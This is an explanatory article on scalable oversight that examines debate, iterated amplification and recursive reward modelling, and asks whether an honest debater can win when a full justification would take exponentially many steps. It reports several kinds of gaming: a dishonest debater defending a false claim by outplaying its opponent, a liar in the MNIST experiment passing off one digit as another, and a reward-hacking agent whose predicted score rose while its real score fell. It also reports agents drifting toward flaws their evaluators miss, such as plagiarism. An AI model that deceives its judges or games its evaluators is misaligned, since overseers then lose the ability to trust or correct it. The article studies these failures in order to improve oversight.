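# Can iterated amplification and debate oversee superhuman tasks when the honest side would need exponentially many steps?

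## What has to be computed, and by whom

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems when people cannot check the results directly. Developers train a model largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, so someone has to tell the two apart, which gets harder as the outputs grow longer and more expert. Several proposals from 2018 try to supervise such work with a small amount of human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human. In iterated amplification, a person works on a hard question with many copies of a model, each handling a smaller part, and the model then learns to imitate the result. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate models trained on harder ones. All three require someone to break a question too large for a person into smaller ones.

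The two debaters are usually called Alice and Bob. Alice makes a claim and defends it, and Bob tries to refute it. Either debater may be honest or dishonest. The judge, a human or a model of one, decides who wins but has far less time and skill than the debaters.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and whether a passage is right depends on how people would read it. But no developer can afford to have lawyers read an entire contract to produce one training label. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for research, with the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. Some of the rules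 the agent should follow appear in no instructions. For example, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one, but if it did, the finished paper might show no sign of it.

Mathematics already produces such work in bulk. A day after OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that even experts struggled to read most of the papers. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read them. But no program can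 decide whether a clause in a contract is fair or a modelling assumption reasonable. Debate and its relatives are meant for work that depends on such judgements.

### Three costs

Suppose Alice delivers a 300-page contract and claims that it does what the client wanted, and Bob denies it. We can measure their debate in three ways. The first is how much the judge has to read before deciding. The second is how much the honest debater has to compute to play well, counted in simulation steps. A simulation step is one step of the disputed computation or argument that a debater must work out. The third is the length of the full written argument, meaning the whole chain of steps behind the answer, each small enough for a human to check, whether or not anyone writes it down.

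The judge may have far less work to do than the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only the bits that the judge reads and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In one of its games, the disputed computation is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its value and its two inputs, and checks that single step. For a circuit of size s, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. This is about 23 bits for a million gates and only 103 bits for 2¹⁰⁰ gates, but in the larger case Alice has to write out about 10³⁰ values and Bob has to search them. A guarantee that the judge will need only a few minutes therefore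 does not show that any real model could play the honest side.

The honest debater's computation can also be much shorter than the full written argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a pull request, a batch of proposed changes to a program. Bob alleges that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob objects to one call to a software library, and the dispute narrows to whether the version of the library in use matches its documentation. A judge can settle that quickly. The debaters skip nearly all of the full written argument, which would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection.

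A system may also reach an answer much faster than anyone could justify it. A Go program picks a move in moments, but no one could write down the complete reason why the move is best, because that reason lies in the tree of all possible continuations, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out.

In this field, "exponentially many steps" refers to the honest debater's computation and the length of the full written argument, not to how much the judge reads, which every serious proposal keeps small.

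### Growth rates and complexity classes

Computer scientists measure how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n, such as the number of symbols in the question. A polynomial number of steps grows like n, n² or some other fixed power of n. An exponential number grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n goes up by one. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second for n² steps and some 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. Faster hardware hardly helps with exponential growth, since a machine a thousand times as fast handles only n = 110 in the time the old one took for n = 100. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

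By convention, a procedure is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time. This definition has held up well in practice, and it suits schemes built out of smaller pieces because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure remains efficient. However, as Aaronson grants, a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless. Conversely, a procedure that takes n^(log₂ n) steps counts as inefficient because that function outgrows every polynomial, yet at n = 100 it needs only about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which take five or six hours on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

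A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved or checked with given computational resources. Five such classes recur in work on debate.

P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve, such as totalling the payments due under a contract. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a solution that such a procedure can check, however hard the solution was to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) uses the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify a proposed list, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all.

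MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, is NP with a checker who may toss coins and sometimes err. An auditor who approves accounts after checking a random sample of receipts works this way. The checker must accept some solution with probability above 2/3 if the answer is "yes", and must accept each purported solution with probability below 1/3 if it is "no".

PSPACE limits memory but does not limit time. Given enough time, a player with a single whiteboard could work out whether Black can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go by following one line of play after another and wiping the whiteboard in between. NEXP goes further because a solution may be exponentially long, so even checking it takes exponential time. Such a problem is like a jigsaw of 2¹⁰⁰ pieces whose shapes all follow from one page of rules.

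Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, but whether NP is larger than P remained open at the start of December 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe it is. The exponential-time hypothesis is the stronger claim that hard NP problems take fully exponential time. OpenAI disproved it, as Computational Complexity reported in October 2026, but NP could still be larger than P.

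Irving and colleagues match the lowest complexity classes to ordinary training methods. If people can perform a task, a model can learn it by imitation, which corresponds to P. If people cannot perform it but can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip, they can reward good attempts, which corresponds to NP. The contract and the research project fit neither class if a person cannot recognise a good one even when shown it.

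### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". A powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats the prover as an AI model and the verifier as a human.

In a well-known toy example, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour, though they look identical to him. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover gets it right every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give the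 verifier excellent evidence of a difference he cannot see.

The example has the two properties that any such protocol needs, completeness and soundness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define both in terms of the honest strategy, which argues for the correct answer within the rules. Completeness means that if Alice's claim is correct and she plays honestly, she wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if her claim is false and Bob plays honestly, she wins with probability at most s, whatever she does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. Their exact values matter little, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them.

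With one prover, the verifier's own questions have to expose a lie, whereas the judge in a debate relies on Bob to expose it. Soundness in practice therefore depends on Bob's ability to carry out his honest strategy. If a winning reply exists but Bob would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps to find it, the judge will reach the wrong answer even though the theorem may still hold. Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

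Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set separate limits on three parts of a protocol: the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of human judgements the judge requests. The original 2018 definition of debate limited the judge to polynomial time but set no limit on the debaters.

### Human judgement as an oracle

The theory also represents the human, using an oracle that answers any question in a single step. The oracle is a function 𝒪 from bit strings to {0, 1}, where 𝒪(u) = 1 means that a human would say "yes" to question u. The parties may ask the oracle questions but may not examine how it produces its answers.

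Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that meet certain criteria, and run a statistical analysis on them. The statistical analysis is ordinary computation, but deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw requires asking the oracle. The whole task is therefore a long computation with human judgements at various points, and the full written argument is the record of that computation.

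The main reason to treat human judgement as a black box is that we can ask people what they think of a clause, but we can't write their opinion down as a formula and manipulate it. A protocol that works for every possible oracle also needs no theory of what people value or how they reason. The considerable drawback is that the most powerful theorems about single provers don't apply, because they work by rewriting the computation as algebra, and a black box can't be rewritten that way.

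The oracle is an idealisation. Real people disagree, so one version of the model lets the oracle answer at random, for example calling a study flawed with probability 3/4 if three in four raters would. The debaters can query the oracle too, which in practice means that the models predict what a human would say, so only the judge's queries take human time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may overestimate the models, because it assumes they can predict human judgments very accurately on any question.

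### The question

For oversight to be practical, the judge must be able to tell whether a model's answer is right with only a handful of queries to the oracle. The model found the answer in polynomial time, but the chain of human-sized steps that would establish whether it is right may be far too long for anyone to write out. A second model, about as capable as the first, also takes part in the game.

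An honest player with unlimited time is no use here, because nobody will ever train one. The honest side should instead need only effort comparable to its opponent's, which is the standard in the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. This has to hold both for an honest Alice defending a true claim and for an honest Bob challenging a false one, though one task may be much harder than the other. The question is whether, when a model can find an answer efficiently, an honest model of similar power can also win the oversight game efficiently.

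## 2018: debate between debaters with unlimited computing power

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so raising one player's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. One model can play both sides and learn from the verdicts. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

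The paper's example is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She also loses if she drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original claim. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, and one unanswered flaw decides it.

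The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The claim could mean either that every false answer has a refutation the judge would accept, or that finding the refutation takes less work than constructing the lie. Their theorem establishes the first for a very large class of questions, but has no bearing on the second because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

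### From P to PSPACE

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, which reads the question q and the players' statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If H works alone, it can handle the problems in P. If one player supplies a statement x for H to check, it can handle the problems in NP.

Now let Bob reply to x with a statement y before H decides. Alice can win exactly when

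∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some x for which H sides with her whatever y Bob chooses. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P, the second level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. The holiday question has this form if a person can compare any two destinations. A person who sees only the word "Alaska" cannot tell whether somewhere better exists, but if somewhere better does exist, Bob will name it, so Alice is safe only if she opens with the best destination.

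Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all", so a debate with a fixed number n of statements reaches level n of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in such a debate gives the right answer.

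The published proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). Alice chooses the statements that follow ∃ ("there is"), Bob chooses those that follow ∀ ("for all"), and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

To see why this form is always available, take a program with m bits of memory, counting its current place in the code as part of the memory. The memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so a program that has not finished after 2ᵐ steps has repeated a state and will loop forever. Suppose Alice claims that after 2ᵐ steps the memory shows "yes". She writes down the state of the memory at the halfway point. Her claim now has two halves: the program gets from the start to her midpoint, and it gets from her midpoint to "yes". If her claim is false, at least one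 half is false. Bob names a false half, Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat this. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. If Alice's claim is true, she writes down the true states and Bob never has a false half to name.

Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE either, because a program with polynomial memory can work out who would win any such debate, just as the player with the whiteboard can work out a game of Go. Irving and colleagues summarise the result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

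The mathematics behind debate is much older than the proposal. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published a theory of "alternating" machines, which at some steps need only one continuation to succeed and at others need all of them to succeed. The problems such a machine can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, and the debate theorem is the same result stated in terms of debaters. In the 1990s Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two provers who compete to persuade a weak referee. Irving and colleagues cite neither work, and they write that they found debate while trying to understand iterated amplification.

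### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but here it would have to test 2ⁿ numbers. In the debate, Alice states the total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob names a half whose count is false. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

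There are six primes among the numbers from 0 to 15. If Alice claims that there are seven, the debate might go as follows.

| Range | Alice's claim | Alice's split | True split | Half that Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15 and finds that it is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count Alice gave before. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes about 200 rounds, and the judge performs about 200 additions and one primality test.

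In the first round, Bob has to know whether Alice's count of the primes below 2¹⁹⁹ is right. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which Lagarias and Odlyzko published in 1987, takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or 2¹⁰⁰ for 200-bit numbers. Platt (2012), in *Computing π(x) Analytically*, used a version of it to count the primes below 10²⁴, which is roughly the range of 80-bit numbers. Cases with 200-bit numbers take about 10¹⁸ times as much work. Later methods are not much faster. *A Note on Algorithms for Computing pₙ* (2025) reports that both leading approaches take a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the range.

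Bob's task gets easier towards the end. With 30 rounds to go, only about a billion numbers remain, and he can test them all. But by then he has already made 170 choices, and for the first hundred the range holds more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. If Alice knows the true counts, she can put her whole error into one half each time, and once Bob picks the other half, she is defending a true count and will win. If he guesses, his chance of being right a hundred times in a row is about one in 10³⁰.

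The theorem relies on unlimited computing power at this step. A false claim must have a false half, but the proof also requires Bob to identify it, which in general means redoing the disputed computation. An honest Alice must do as much computation, since she has to state correct counts for whichever range Bob picks. If neither player can count the primes, Alice may well fail to defend a false total under questioning, but she will also fail to defend the true one.

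### When the honest side can afford to play

The same holds for a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge checks one step after 100 rounds, but Bob has to know the state at the midpoint, which usually means running 2⁹⁹ steps. Some simulations have shortcuts. For example, the second hand of a clock that starts at zero points to 16 after 2¹⁰⁰ ticks, because 16 is the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 60. A few lines of arithmetic give this answer, so both players can play honestly with very little computation, even though the full written argument is 2¹⁰⁰ steps long. An argument of this length therefore makes honest play infeasible only when the players have no faster way to tell which parts are true.

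Nobody has proved that such shortcuts are missing in general. If P equals PSPACE, honest players can always find their moves in polynomial time. A proof that P differs from NP would rule this out, but Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from a human or a machine. Better algorithms also keep appearing. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the algorithm OpenAI used to refute the exponential-time hypothesis can even count the solutions of a broad class of logical formulas, and that for every c above zero it needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps when n is large. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ for the primes therefore applies only to known methods, and a faster one may exist.

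Oversight is difficult when a model can find an answer with little computation but the reasons for it are still exponentially large, as with a good move in Go. The number of 200-bit primes doesn't pose this problem, because no model could compute it and so there would be no answer to oversee. Irving and colleagues suggest that two systems can debate whether a Go position is won by playing it out, with a novice as judge who checks the rules and counts the score. The result would settle the question if both systems played perfectly. If the systems are merely strong players, Irving and colleagues regard the result as evidence, just as an amateur who watches two professionals can infer that the winner is probably the better player.

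But this is evidence about the players rather than the position they are debating. A better player can win from a lost position, so a false claim by Alice survives if she outplays Bob. Irving and colleagues write that the debaters must be about equally strong, since an Alice who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. They propose using the same model on both sides. This removes any difference in skill, but it doesn't help when defending the lie takes ordinary skill and refuting it takes a search that neither player can perform. Arguments of this kind soon appeared in trials with human debaters.

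### What the proposal conceded

Irving and colleagues present their complexity results only as analogies and do not expect tractable learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They take their theorem to show that the judge need not be the bottleneck, and that in principle only the models' capacity and our ability to train them limit what debate can achieve. They also list unlimited computing power and error-free judges among the simplifications that a richer theory should remove.

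Irving and colleagues discuss several worries about computation. No practical system can play optimally, so it matters how nearly optimal debaters behave. They hope these debaters would still try to be honest and would sometimes miss arguments without meaning to mislead, but they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument". The prime-counting game gives some reason for doubt, since Bob can name the right half in 199 rounds out of 200 and still lose. Training might also go in circles, with both players learning to be honest and then forgetting how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

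Playing the debate game may also take more capacity than knowing the answer. A model trained by debate would then be weaker than one trained in some other way, and developers would be less inclined to use debate. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, so strong models may do it without being told to, and that we may not want answers that no one can explain. With the second reply, they concede the point for any task where finding a good answer is much easier than justifying it. Debate would remain safe for such tasks only in the sense that people would decline to use the answers.

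They suggest two measures that might help a struggling Bob. One is to let each player see the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it works out its statements. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute", but the judge needs a refutation. If Alice knows where her argument goes wrong, Bob may be able to locate the error from her activations. Otherwise, he still has to search for it.

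The other measure is to reward players for admitting ignorance when they can show that the admission is justified. In a game with a limit of 100 moves, Alice might say that the outcome depends on play beyond the limit. Bob then tries to win within 100 moves while she tries to hold out, and the judge sees who was right. This works when the debate is too short for the question, but less well when the debaters lack the computing power to find the flaw, because Bob would have to convince the judge that Alice does not know something that he does not know either. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people might fail to notice cases in which Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob could not win by pointing this out.

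Another limitation is that the halving protocol works only for deterministic simulations, in which each state determines the next. Suppose a simulated share price rises or falls by one unit a day on the toss of a fair coin. Alice can report that it rose on each of the next hundred days. Every step is plausible, so Bob has no false step to lead the judge to, yet the whole history has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Bob could point out that such a long run of rises is very unlikely, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a statistic that exposes the deception. The theorem still holds if the question specifies every coin toss in advance by fixing the seed of the random number generator. However, they think practical agents probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially when the simulated system is chaotic, and they leave a natural protocol for random simulations as an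 open problem.

### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues ran their one formal experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image and the judge saw none of it. The honest player claimed the correct digit and the liar claimed another. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, for a total of six or four, and could not misreport a pixel. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. To make the test stricter, Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of them succeeded. Under this rule,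 the honest player won on 88.9% of the images when six pixels were revealed and on 85.2% when four were.

Part of the gain comes from narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two, and the rest comes from requiring the liar to commit to one digit in advance. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Honesty then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, and these figures are fairer to compare with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. In most of the successful lies, the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could have shown an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

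None of this tests whether an honest debater has enough computing power to find a flaw. The experimenters gave the honest player the correct digit, so it had nothing to work out. Each game lasted at most six moves, and the players chose each move by running 10,000 trial games with full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit of debaters that make no generalisation errors. They acknowledge that they used debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. The results are evidence that a weak judge does better when opponents select what it sees. The same limitation applies to the informal games in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel each. The players found it extremely difficult to lie, but the honest player only had to look at the picture.

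*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a more general model inspired by the pixel game. The world is a list of features, and the debaters know all of them and reveal one per turn. The judge updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Optimal play leads to the truth if one debater can reveal every feature the answer depends on, but the verdict can be as wrong as possible if the answer depends on even one more. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if twenty features all hold, the judge treats each as an independent coin toss, and each debater may reveal ten. The honest debater reveals ten that hold, and the dishonest one reveals irrelevant features. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten hold at 1 in 1,024, so "no" wins even though the true answer is "yes".

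These debaters have perfect knowledge and play perfectly, so more computing power would not help them. They fail because they can only reveal single facts. If the honest debater could instead claim that all twenty features hold, the opponent would have to name one that fails, and the judge could settle the debate by checking that one feature. Kovařík and Carey therefore think that such high-level claims are critical to the success of debate. Alice's counts serve the same purpose in the prime-counting game, where she would otherwise have to present the primes one at a time. These claims keep the debate short enough for a human judge, but Bob can challenge a false summary effectively only if he can tell that it is false, so he has to do the work that the judge is spared.

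## 2018: iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks that one person can neither perform nor judge. During training, that person works with several copies of the model, without an opposing debater.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement would be poor, and waiting to see how a system performs provides new data only after ten years. But the person can ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. In amplification, the human who combines the answers makes value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and the model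 is supposed to learn these along with the skill.

### The algorithm

Amplify(X) is a system made up of a human H and the copies of a model X that H can call on. Given a question Q, H thinks of a useful subquestion, passes it to X, reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer A to Q. X then trains on the pair (Q, A), so it learns to give H's answer directly, without the subquestions.

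At the start X answers at random, and the composite can do only what H can do alone. X learns to copy the composite's simple answers. H can then hand simple questions to X and answer slightly harder ones, X learns these too, and the cycle repeats. H does not have to organise the copies of X well, because X can still learn from them if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

Human time is scarce, so a second model, the human predictor H′, does most of H's work. Four processes run in parallel. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer. H′ trains on these records. H′ and X answer many more questions together. X trains on the results. H′ has less to learn than X because it only chooses subquestions and combines answers. However, X's answers change throughout training, so H has to keep supplying new examples.

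### A tree that nobody builds

Suppose H splits a question into ten subquestions, each of those is split into ten more, and this continues for twelve levels. The tree then has a trillion leaf questions. At one minute each, a person would need about 1.9 million years to answer them.

Amplification avoids this work by training one level at a time. Once X can answer questions that would take eleven levels of splitting, the composite can answer a twelve-level question with ten calls to X. If each of the twelve stages used a million training questions, training would take 120 million calls, about a ten-thousandth of what the full tree for a single question would need. If all goes well, X comes to approximate what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H", and it answers questions without splitting them.

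The ideal version is a massive tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that amplification reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Instead of carrying out the trillion steps, real training has to rely on X already answering each subquestion correctly when H asks it, and nobody expands the tree below a subanswer to check.

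This is realistic only if X can find a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues expect that it often will, and that the trained model may treat a problem as a whole instead of retracing H's steps. But some problems that are easy to split have no known shortcut. If H counts the primes below 2²⁰⁰ by halving the range, as in the debate, X eventually has to count the primes in ranges too long for any known method. The composite then adds up X's wrong counts, and X learns the resulting totals.

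### How one wrong subanswer spreads

Suppose that at an early stage X learns a price for tunnelling that is a tenth of the true one. At the next stage, the composite uses this price to estimate construction costs, and X learns the estimates. The composite then compares total costs, and X learns that underground lines are cheap. Even though H combines the answers correctly at every stage, X recommends the underground design when H finally asks which transit design is better, and its answer does not mention the tunnelling price.

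The damage depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose X gets 99.9% of leaf questions right, its errors are independent, and each higher answer is right only if all ten subanswers are. Then 99% of answers are right one level up, 90% two levels up and 37% three levels up. Four levels up, fewer than one in 20,000 are right, and the tree in the example has twelve levels. If each higher answer is instead the average of ten estimates, an error in one leaf shrinks to a tenth at the first level and a hundredth at the second. Training may also smooth out scattered mistakes, because a network that fits the general pattern need not reproduce every wrong label, but it will learn a consistent mistake such as the tunnelling price.

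### Five problems with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five toy problems. In one, X sees a permutation, a table that sends each of 64 items to one of the same 64, with no two sent to the same one. X has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 steps through the table. To follow an item for thirteen steps, H asks X where it ends up after six, asks where that result ends up after six more, and looks up the last step in the table. The other four problems were to evaluate a variable in a list of 64 definitions, sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of the group a point belongs to.

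A short program played H in place of a human and split each question by a hard-coded rule. X learned all five problems almost as quickly as an identical model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification called the program 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. Christiano and colleagues say amplification needed so few calls because splitting a question is much simpler than answering it. But amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the training answers first.

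The errors grew only slightly from one depth to the next. On the permutation problem, the composite at each depth was a little less accurate than X was at the depth below, because it needed several correct answers from X. X was always a little less accurate than the composite it imitated.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because they used hard-coded rules, their results leave open the main question of whether humans can split up interesting real tasks and whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. The training questions also have to cover every kind of subquestion that H might ask. This was easy to arrange for problems with known decompositions, but for real tasks it would be up to the designer.

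The experiments also left out the hardest case for oversight, because every problem had a shortcut. In the list of definitions, the first eight variables are constants and each later one depends on two earlier ones. If each depended on the two just before it, the tree of subquestions below the last variable would have about 590 billion leaves. Christiano and colleagues chose the earlier variables at random, which usually gives far smaller trees. Either way, working down the list once and writing down each value takes only 64 steps. The results are good evidence that a network can learn such a shortcut from decompositions alone, but not evidence about tasks where a model finds good answers easily and has no quick way to get the subanswers that would justify them.

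### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, people rate what an agent produces, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to get high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends this to work that people cannot rate unaided. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, and A₂ helps the user evaluate the work of A₃.

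For example, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read a whole book to give one rating. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train the helpers directly. For an agent that writes research papers, a helper would check whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately.

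The scheme assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging whether "yes" is right can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to write. But this requires an explanation of manageable length, and a good move in Go may not have one. They also cite the common belief that P differs from NP as support, but that belief gives little support for tasks outside NP, where a solution may be hard to check as well as to find.

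Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification in which the user and helpers together supply rewards instead of answers to imitate. It shares a weakness with iterated amplification, because a helper's mistake affects the training of the next agent. They leave open whether such errors accumulate, or whether ensembles of agents and an active search for mistakes could reduce them. If the errors stayed bounded, one could argue by induction that each agent in the chain is aligned because the one before it was.

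Training for reward is also dangerous because the new agent will tend towards whatever its evaluators overlook. If no helper checks a novel for plagiarism, the agent is not penalised for copying. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent was trained against a frozen reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. The calculation that assumes independent errors may therefore be too optimistic, since training pushes the agent towards outputs that its evaluators misjudge.

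### Who has to find the decomposition?

The hope behind all these schemes, called the factored cognition hypothesis, is roughly that people can settle any question by splitting it into small enough pieces. Rohin Shah, in a comment on Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, distinguished a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, for any question, a human can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. In the weak form, every correct answer has some tree of subquestions behind it that a human could verify, though not necessarily find. To verify the tree, the human must be able to check each leaf directly and each higher answer on the assumption that the ones below it are correct, and must never approve a wrong answer when the subanswers are right.

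Amplification needs the strong form because H supplies the decompositions, but debate can work with the weak form if the debaters can find the tree. One example is the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A person could split it by asking whether such a group exists with Anna in it and whether one exists without her, and then do the same for the next user, but the number of cases doubles each time. In a debate, Alice names the 300. If two of them are not friends, Bob names the pair, and the judge checks that one friendship.

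This makes the human's job easy only because Alice has already found the group. As Shah notes, one might derive the strong form from the weak one by letting the human search through all possible trees, so the difference between them depends on the assumed computing budget. The weak form also sets no limit on the size of the tree, so the tree may be too large for any real debater to find.

Demski's post defends debate without assuming either form. Demski supposes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that a human would accept, and that every bad defeater has one too. A player gains one point for a convincing defeater and loses two if the opponent defeats the player's own statement. Demski roughly estimates that these scores favour honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth, so the argument still depends on how hard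 defeaters are to find.

### Amplification and debate compared

Irving and colleagues compared the roles in amplification with those in debate. Amplification needs someone to answer questions, someone to ask subquestions and someone to combine the answers. The answerer resembles one debater, and the person combining the answers resembles the judge. The questioner resembles the other debater, except that it learns to imitate human questions and has no incentive to expose a bad answer. In theory the schemes have similar power, since adversarial games of polynomial length and recursion of polynomial depth both lead to PSPACE.

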